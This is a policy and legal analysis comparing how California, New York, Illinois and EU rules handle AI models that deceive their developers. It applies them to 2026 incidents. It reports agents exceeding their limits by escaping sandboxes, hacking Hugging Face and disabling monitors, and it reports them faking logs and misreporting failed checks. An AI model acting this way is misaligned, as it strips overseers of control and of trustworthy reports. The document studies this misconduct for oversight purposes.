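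The amendments broadened the duty to report incidents in one respect. By July the bill applied only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, but the version the California Legislature passed requires every frontier developer to report. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The trade groups also asked for more flexibility while a company is still investigating, and for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The final act kept the 15-day deadline and has no correction period.

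The same events come out differently under the three texts:

| Event | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent openly switches off its monitor and harms nobody | Yes, if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | No | No |
| A model copies its weights to a rented server and harms nobody | Yes, on the same condition | Probably yes | Only if it also deceives the developer and the risk condition is met |
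| An agent rewrites a log to hide a credential for resisting shutdown | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent rewrites a log to hide a ten-minute overrun | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| A model first crosses its developer's own danger threshold | No | Yes | No |

Another difference is that SB 1047 would have required the incident to increase the risk, while SB 53, the enacted law, requires the way the model deceives to *demonstrate* increased risk. Under SB 53, the deception can therefore be evidence of a danger that already existed, which makes this part of its wording better for catching deception early.

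### New York gave up the broader definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before the deception clause appeared in SB 53. The New York drafters followed the vetoed California bill, and their list of safety incidents also began with a frontier model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. The other incidents were the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. The original act therefore covered a model acting on its own without deceiving anyone, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

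The California committee said in both its analyses of SB 53 that the two bills defined critical incidents similarly. The definitions did overlap on stolen weights and actual disasters. But for misconduct by the model, New York's test was whether the behaviour was unrequested, and California's was whether the model had deceived its developer. Many events meet New York's test but not California's.

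New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill that the legislature has passed. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out in October 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul could use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. It added that aligned laws would be easier to defend against the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the act's original list with California's four kinds of incident, including the deception clause.

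New York gained some things from the exchange. Companies can now use one definition in both California and New York, and have less reason to argue that state laws conflict. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50. The new clause also covers a model that hides its activity from its developer because a user told it to. The old item about unrequested behaviour did not cover this, although the item on unauthorised use might have.

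California's wording is also easier to apply to agents, because evidence of deception narrows down which actions a company needs to examine. An agent told to fix a bug may install a software package, restart a server or edit a nearby file without being specifically asked to. The original act's risk condition would have excluded nearly all of these actions, but a company would still have needed a way to decide which unrequested actions to examine.

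New York's amended law loses more coverage than it gains. If an agent openly defeats its controls, or someone steals a dangerous model's weights, the law now requires a report only once a person is killed or injured. The amendment also added an exclusion for evaluations. The original act would probably have covered deception already, because an agent that secretly creates a credential and rewrites a log has done something nobody asked for, and a control has failed.

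A company has good reason to worry more about deception than about open misconduct, because it can see and correct open misconduct but may not notice deception. The same point is a weaker defence of the exchange, which limits what the company tells the state, since officials will not hear about an openly disabled monitor unless the company reports it.

New York also reduced the penalties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones. The amended maximums are $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days.

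### Illinois copied the clause and changed the procedure

Illinois had even less time to test the wording. According to the history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill had been dormant for about a year when its sponsor filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The legislature finished work on it on 29 May, 18 days after the first amendment.

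The Illinois act's deception clause is the same in substance. The act's best-known addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, but two procedural differences have more effect on whether a deception gets reported.

Illinois applies a "reasonable belief" standard to reporting, as SB 1047 would have done. If a developer's engineer finds a falsified log on 4 March and colleagues understand by 5 March what the agent was doing, they probably have a reasonable belief then. The company cannot easily claim that the incident became reportable only on 1 April, when its experts finished assessing the risk.

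In New York, when the deadline starts could matter more than how long it is. When Hochul's office announced the agreed changes in December 2025, it described the deadline as 72 hours from *determining* that an incident had occurred. Under that description, a company that determined this on 1 April would have to report by 4 April. California's longer limit would expire on 19 March if it runs from the engineer's discovery.

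The second difference is that Illinois officials can explain what they expect. According to LegiScan, the state's emergency management agency must issue guidance as well as run the reporting system, in consultation with the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower rule-making power, which lets it designate federal rules that meet the act's standards. The Illinois agency could publish examples of deceptive techniques, or say whether fooling an automated monitor counts as deceiving the developer.

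| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception clause | Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same in substance | Same in substance |
| Timing of the report | 15 days from discovering the incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Depends on a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
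| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
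| Reporting duty takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

A developer covered by all three laws will probably handle a suspected deception through one internal process. The safest process would use the earliest starting point and the shortest deadline of the three laws, so California could receive reports sooner than its own law requires. But because the laws share this wording, a company that decides an incident falls outside California's clause can make the same argument in New York and Illinois, and all three states may receive no report. Under the original RAISE Act, New York might still have received one.

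## How does the EU code of practice deal with deceptive models?

Most of the European rules apply before any incident occurs. Before a company offers one of the most capable models in the European Union, it must look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm, including by deceiving people. It must then estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The AI Act creates these duties, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail.

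### The AI Act, the Code and its signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. (A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.) Providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources;
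- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not mention deception, but deception matters under it because a tendency to deceive can be a source of systemic risk and a deceptive model can make an evaluation unreliable.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of them led work on the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on deception. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. However, the chapter states that adherence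 is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments on deception as the others. Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Many of the other signatories are small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

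The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident.

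The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about model safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

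According to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases.

### Where deception appears in the Code

The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, mentions deception and related behaviour in several places:

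| Place in the chapter | Wording | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" | Use this definition of deception throughout |
| Appendix 1.3.1, capabilities | "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive"; "capabilities to evade human oversight" | Consider them as possible sources of risk |
| Appendix 1.3.2, propensities | "misalignment with human intent"; "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)"; "lack of performance reliability" | Consider them as possible sources of risk |
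| Appendix 1.4, specified systemic risks | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Always assess this risk, called loss of control |
| Appendix 3.2, evaluations | "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)" | Use state-of-the-art techniques to do so |
| Appendix 4.4, insider threats | "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" | Protect against the model as well as against staff |

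Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists deception among the possible sources of loss of control, along with misalignment, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Providers therefore assess deception because it might lead to loss of control, not as a separate risk.

The glossary's definition is close to Park and colleagues' but leaves out their condition that the model pursues some outcome other than the truth. Read literally, it would cover a model that consistently gives the wrong dose for a particular drug, because that model also systematically produces false beliefs. The drafters probably did not intend this, since Appendix 1.3.2 separately lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate". The overlap does little harm at this stage, because the provider has to consider both as sources of risk.

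The word "systematically" is the more important limit. If the hospital's coding agent lies once about a safety check, that probably isn't deception under the Code, though a habit of lying about failed checks would be. California's deception clause can apply to a single event, but it covers only deception of the developer. The Code covers false beliefs "in others", including customers, outside testers and regulators.

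The Code also requires providers to consider both a model's capabilities and its propensities. A model might be able to write a convincing false log entry when a tester asks for one, yet never do so in ordinary work, which is capability without propensity. Another model might have the propensity but little capability, often claiming to have run checks that it skipped, but so clumsily that anyone who opens the log can see the truth. A model that has both is the most worrying.

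The final text also treats deception as a source of risk regardless of its cause, so a provider does not have to establish whether a deceptive habit came from a flaw in training or from deliberate tampering before it assesses the danger. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) said that the measures might need to distinguish intentional from unintentional risks, "including instances of misalignment". The final list of specified risks makes a similar distinction by subject. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern what people could do with a model, while the entry on loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour.

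### The instruction to guard against deception in tests

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. A model can underperform in a test because it has too little computing time or lacks a tool, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The appendix requires providers to minimise both kinds of underperformance. It suggests adjusting the computing time, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower task).

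More computing time helps a model that ran out of time, but gives a sandbagging model no reason to try harder. Fine-tuning is more promising against sandbagging, because training that rewards correct answers may bring out an ability the model was hiding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the appendix with what developers reported about their tests. The practices it recorded include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, which mainly address innocent causes of poor performance.

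Appendix 3.4 of the Code also requires that evaluation teams get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations and chain of thought. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. These provisions make deception easier to detect, but researchers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

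### Harmful manipulation is a separate risk

Deception also appears under harmful manipulation, another of the four risks that providers must always assess. Appendix 1.4 describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at very large numbers of people or at individuals who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods, and says that such manipulation could undermine democratic processes.

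A model that held long, tailored conversations with two million voters and misled them about an election would fit this description. A model that misled a single finance minister during a banking crisis might also fit, because the minister's decision can affect millions of people. The coding agent's false statement to one engineer would not fit, even if deliberate.

This focus on scale follows from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. An individual deceptive output rarely meets these conditions unless the same model produces it for a very large number of people. The Act separately bans certain manipulative AI systems, whether or not they pose a systemic risk.

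The two categories can overlap. If a model lied to the head of a company's safety team to keep its access to the training cluster, it would be deceiving an important decision-maker. But loss of control would still be the more natural category, because the main danger would be that the company could lose its ability to restrict the model.

### What happens to a model that misreports failed checks

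Suppose a provider tests a new coding agent on 1,000 tasks in which a safety check always fails. The agent reports a pass on 40 of them, and its working notes show that it knew the check had failed. The provider has measured a 4 per cent tendency to deceive.

**Identification.** The provider must assess loss of control in any case, so its first task is to write scenarios in which this tendency could contribute to it. In one scenario, the provider uses the agent to maintain the software that monitors its other models. The agent falsely reports that a monitor is working, so nobody notices when another model starts to misbehave.

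**Analysis.** The provider then has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose the agent will handle 10,000 maintenance jobs a day and one check in a hundred will fail. At the measured rate, those 100 failed checks will lead to four false reports a day. If other safeguards catch nine in ten, about 12 false reports a month will go unnoticed. The provider still has to judge how many of those could disable something important. Under the Code, the provider can give the overall risk a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, if it can support that rating.

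Deception can stop a model's release when a signatory decides whether to proceed. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take appropriate measures, such as keeping the model off the market, restricting access to it or recalling it.

The company decides what "acceptable" means. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities, but they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". This explains why the tiers in OpenAI's framework mostly describe what a model can do.

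That optional part could determine whether the coding agent reaches the company's critical tier. Suppose the tier covers models that can escape the company's monitoring in most attempts. The agent gets past the safeguards only one time in ten, so it falls below the tier. If the company had added a second criterion, such as misreporting more than 1 per cent of failed checks, the same test result would put the agent in the tier. Either version of the framework could satisfy the requirement for measurable tiers.

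Besides identifying the tier, the company must justify its use of the tiers and apply a safety margin to account for weak tests and for safeguards the model might circumvent. A company that released the agent would have to explain why 12 unnoticed false reports a month were acceptable when some might concern the company's own monitoring systems.

The Code does not specify which executive makes the final decision. It suggests that a board committee or other independent body oversee risk management, and that a senior executive who is not responsible for research or products monitor it. The company must also describe to the AI Office how it reached the decision. An executive who wants to launch the product can still strongly influence the decision.

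**Mitigation.** If the company decides that the risk is too high, it can retrain the agent, add a program that compares every report with the test log, or limit the agent to less sensitive work. It must then assess the risk again. If retraining reduced the false reports from 40 to 5 in 1,000, the agent might have become more honest or just better at hiding its lies. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a provider may have to report, as a limit of its safeguards, that training on examples of bad behaviour has made later instances harder to identify. Comparing reports with logs is safer because it works regardless of what the agent has learned.

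**Documentation and reporting.** The company must set out its results in a Safety and Security Model Report and give it to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report has to include:

- the model's capabilities and propensities;
- the relevant evaluation results, and how the company obtained them;
- the safeguards and their limits;
- a detailed justification for treating the remaining risk as acceptable;
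- at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

If the agent lies in 4 per cent of the tasks, there is about an 82 per cent chance that five samples will contain no lies. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to provide any records that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample. The office would also see the overall figure of 40 in 1,000.

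The code does not require the AI Office to approve the release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its justification. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to intervene with its own powers, but the company still makes the first decision about whether to release the model.

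After release, the company must update the Model Report and reassess the risk if it gives the agent new tools and the agent's rate of false reports rises materially. For its most capable models, it must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Companies have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

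### When deception becomes a serious incident

Article 55 also requires reports after something goes wrong. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
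- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline under the Code depends on what happened:

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

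The reporting deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Suppose the hospital's coding agent lies about its safety check, the new scheduling system fails, and a patient dies on 4 March. If the provider learns on 20 March that its model was involved, the first report is due by 30 March. The deception matters only because it helped cause the death, so an honest mistake with the same result would have the same deadline.

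California's deception clause would probably not cover this lie to a customer. The European duty also works better for models inside other companies' products, because providers must tell users and the firms that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. This gives a provider a better chance of hearing from the hospital.

If the agent lies and no harm results, the lie is normally not a serious incident, even if it was deliberate and the engineer discovered it only by luck.

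Security breaches are a possible exception. The agent that secretly created an administrator's credential on a research cluster and rewrote the log hurt nobody. But if it had used the credential to reach a model's stored weights, the event would fit the Code's definition of "(self-)exfiltration", which covers access as well as copying, and the provider would have five days to report it. The duty to report would arise from the security breach, so it would apply even if the agent had recorded its access accurately.

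This exception raises a legal difficulty because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches as such, and according to the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own terms. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that causes no further harm. This seems a poor reading of the Code, since it would make the five-day deadline largely redundant, but the argument might be stronger under the Act itself. A signatory could avoid the dispute by reporting the breach.

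The Code also uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The unused credential may well qualify. The provider does not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, but must take it into account when identifying risks. If the near miss materially undermines the justification for releasing the model, the provider must also update its Model Report. The AI Office could learn about the deception from the update, though the only deadline for completing it is a "reasonable amount of time", after which the provider has five business days to send it.

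Incident reports are much more detailed than the description on California's form. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, must include an analysis of the cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that the model circumvented. With that information, officials would have a reasonable chance of telling deception from error.

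### Is the Code too vague?

The Code's key terms leave a lot of room for interpretation. For example, safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The definition doesn't specify how often a model may deceive its overseers. One company might accept the 4 per cent agent and another might reject it, and both could claim to follow the Code.

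When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Fixed limits on deception would reduce the uncertainty, but they would probably strengthen the complaint that the Code goes too far.

The drafters had already written in the March 2025 draft that measures should be specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them, but that the Code also had to allow rapid updates as the technology changed. They dropped the idea of key performance indicators (fixed measures of compliance) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. They also wanted the Code to recognise any less burdensome method that a provider could show was at least as safe.

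This is a reasonable answer for deception in particular, because there is no agreed way to measure it. A legal limit of 1 per cent would mean little if each company could choose its own test, and if there were a single official test, developers could soon start training their models to pass it. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods also becomes more demanding as research improves, without any change to the text.

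This answer is weaker on the question of who should set the limit. The code could have required tiers to include propensities while letting companies choose the exact figures. Providers would then at least have had to decide in advance how much deceptive behaviour to tolerate. As written, the code lets a provider measure a model's tendency to deceive, report it and leave it out of the tiers, as long as the provider can defend its overall decision.

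Much therefore depends on whether officials challenge weak justifications in risk assessments by companies that know far more about their models than the officials do. In a statement issued with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to provide continuing guidance and to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The EU added 38 people to the office shortly before enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

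### Assessment beforehand, reports afterwards

The Code requires a company to check a model for deception before releasing it, while the deception clause in the three American states' laws requires a report after a model has deceived its developer. One regulator can therefore learn of deceptive behaviour that the other does not.

The coding agent's 40 false reports belong in the European Model Report, because they are evidence of a propensity. California's deception clause would not require the company to report them, because the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. If the company decided that the risk was unacceptable, the Code would also require it to hold back the agent or make it safer, whereas the deception clause requires only a report.

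The result is the opposite for the rewritten log on the research cluster. The developer would have 15 days to report it to California, but if the agent had not reached any model weights or caused any harm, the European AI Office might learn about it only from a later update to the Model Report. The developer's tests might never have revealed the behaviour, particularly if the agent could recognise when it was being tested, so the report to California could be the first that any regulator heard of it.

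## Did the incidents of 2026 meet the legal test?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. California officials took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. When they discussed the law publicly, they talked about deaths, injuries and damage, but not about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

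### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It also switched off some safeguards that its released products have, so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

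Some agents had been getting round their restrictions since May. In training runs that month, they could not reach files their tasks required, so they left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

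| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in the hacking test gain administrator access to the package service, and one then creates a lasting account there |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find the account and take the service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
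| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of a report by METR. METR investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the server workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

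METR also found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs matter most for the deception clause because they suggest that the agents did more than break in.

OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the incident. These limits leave it unclear what OpenAI knew and when, which matters because California's reporting deadline runs from the date of discovery.

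### Why California said no report was due

If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, any report to California was due by 4 August. Six days later, two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services whether any reports had arrived. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow does not answer yes or no. He says that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the law's threshold.

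Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: enough computing power, enough spending, and either death or injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Snow replied that his office was still evaluating the thresholds. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange. Her list is wrong for the deception clause, which requires signs of an increased risk of harm on that scale, not actual harm.

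Snow had already told the committees that the recent incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but whether this incident was also a case of deception is a separate question.

The state's position is sound on the other three kinds of critical safety incident. They all require actual harm, and nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

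Some press coverage made the deception clause easy to overlook. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion appears only in the deception clause, which the article did not mention. Readers who relied on the article would have had no reason to ask whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

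OpenAI did not offer a legal classification at the hearing. Its witness, John Lindsay, said that terms such as loss of control have both technical and legal meanings, and that the company would return to the committee when its investigation was over.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Much of what the agents did was intrusion without deception. An agent can get past a network restriction, use someone else's password or copy private code without misleading anyone at OpenAI. Some of the agents' methods tricked Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face is a third party, and the clause covers only deception of the developer.

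The message board is weak evidence too. The agents built the first board with credentials OpenAI had given them, and a team at the company noticed it within weeks. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not grasp its significance in early July, but that may show only that the company's teams failed to share what they knew. The agents found a new way to leave messages after OpenAI restricted the service, but they could have done that without trying to hide it.

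Faking the logs, by contrast, was plainly a deceptive technique, because it created a false record of what an agent had done. Whether the technique was "against the frontier developer" depends on who used the logs. If OpenAI's staff or monitoring programs relied on them to supervise the agents, the agents deceived OpenAI about the actions it was trying to monitor.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to do well on the test, since it describes their actions as a by-product of attempts to solve it. An agent might have altered a log to satisfy the program that scored its answers, not to escape supervision. That would be cheating, but it would count as subversion of "controls or monitoring" only on a broad reading of those words.

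But an agent that wants a good score may also intend to subvert the monitor. It may hide what it is doing because a person who saw it would stop the run, and the agent would then fail the task. The clause is about the purpose of the deceptive technique, and that purpose can serve another goal. The agents' working notes from around the time they changed the logs would be the best evidence of which explanation is right.

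### Was the test designed to elicit this behaviour?

OpenAI's most obvious defence is the evaluation exclusion, because the company asked its agents to hack and removed safeguards that would normally have stopped them. Hacking ordinarily involves hiding one's tracks, so a test of hacking will often lead a model to do that too. If a developer had to report every trick a model used in such a test, it might run fewer tests, or easier ones, and learn less about what its models could do.

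The argument against the exclusion starts with the words "this behavior", which refer to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether agents could find and exploit security flaws. It built the sandbox to contain the agents and calls what they did "unintended". Lindsay told the hearing that three unusual conditions had come together: the improvised message channel, a very persistent prototype, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had planned for the reduced safeguards, but not for a message channel.

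The purpose of the exclusion also counts against OpenAI. A researcher who tries to make a model lie expects a lie and can contain the experiment. OpenAI did not expect its agents to leave the sandbox, and did not link them to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. If the exclusion covered every hacking test, the law would exempt the tests in which a model is most likely to do real damage.

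The exclusion therefore probably does not apply. It is even less likely to apply to the events of May, which happened in training runs.

### Did the deception demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe?

The agents' conduct fits the act's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight (Snow said no human had directed the intrusions), and they evaded their developer's control. It is still unclear whether the incident showed a materially greater chance of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

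OpenAI can argue that the attack showed very little about real-world danger. The main model was a prototype, the company had deliberately turned safeguards off, and OpenAI says the protections in its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

It also has a good argument from the text, which requires the model to use deception "in a manner" that demonstrates the increased risk. The faked logs, and not just the hack, must therefore be part of the reason for alarm. The agents may have got as far as they did mainly because staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July. An accurate log might not have changed either decision.

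But OpenAI's own response suggests that its view of the risk changed. Lindsay said the company had completely redesigned its testing environment. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the right test is whether a careful developer would revise its assessment of catastrophic risk more than trivially, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its own assessment had not changed that much.

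It also makes more sense to assess the faked logs together with the hack. Hundreds of agents that can break into a company are dangerous, and more so if they also falsify the records that would help someone stop them. OpenAI also reports that it trained the agents behind the July message board while the earlier board and the internet access were available, so the model may have learned in training to look for such openings. If so, the problem could reappear in other tests and perhaps in ordinary work.

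So the better view is that OpenAI had to report the incident if the faked logs were ones it used to supervise its agents. If they were not, the state's conclusion was right, but its public explanation was incomplete.

The state may also have been right given what it knew at the time, since METR published its findings in late August, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. But a developer's deadline starts when the developer itself discovers the incident, and OpenAI may have known about the logs sooner. Even if OpenAI learned of them only from METR's report, the 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-September.

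### Other incidents

The agents' takeover of the package service in June resembles the earlier example of an agent that hides an administrator's credential on its developer's cluster. OpenAI's agents also gave themselves lasting, unapproved access to a system that many of its research jobs shared. The main uncertainty is whether they disguised this access, because an undisguised, unauthorised account is a security breach but not deception. METR's review covered this period, so some of the faked logs may come from this episode. If they do, and staff understood what had happened when they found the account on 5 July, a report was due by 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

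The day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model. According to KQED, the model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The escape defeated a control, but posting on a public website does little to hide the model's actions from its developer. The clause does not cover the incident unless the model also disguised what it was doing.

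OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 test logs, and it found three cases in which its own models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside firm that ran the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open, although the instructions said there was none. The real organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets.

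In this case the instructions were false, and the model did not have to mislead Anthropic to reach the internet. Guru said that Claude had realised it was online, which makes its continued hacking more troubling. But failing to stop is different from deceiving the developer, and she did not describe any attempt to hide the access. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant the statutory definition, the clause could not cover that model.

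Another Anthropic case shows the exclusion working as legislators probably intended. In April, KQED reported, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for an escape, so most of this behaviour was what the test was meant to produce. The test was not meant to produce the route to the internet, but KQED describes no deception in that step.

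OpenAI's October disclosure comes closest to the wording of the clause. The company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert is a form of concealment because it hides something the developer has arranged to be told. Disabling a monitor might not be, if the agent did it openly. The exclusion applies only if OpenAI discovered the behaviour in a test built to elicit it.

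The phrase "able to" leaves some doubt about whether agents did this in real work or only could have. If an agent suppressed an alert to conceal an action that its monitors would have stopped, and the action was serious enough to bear on catastrophic risk, OpenAI probably had to report the incident. If the agent only silenced a noisy warning that was slowing its work, the incident probably would not meet the final condition.

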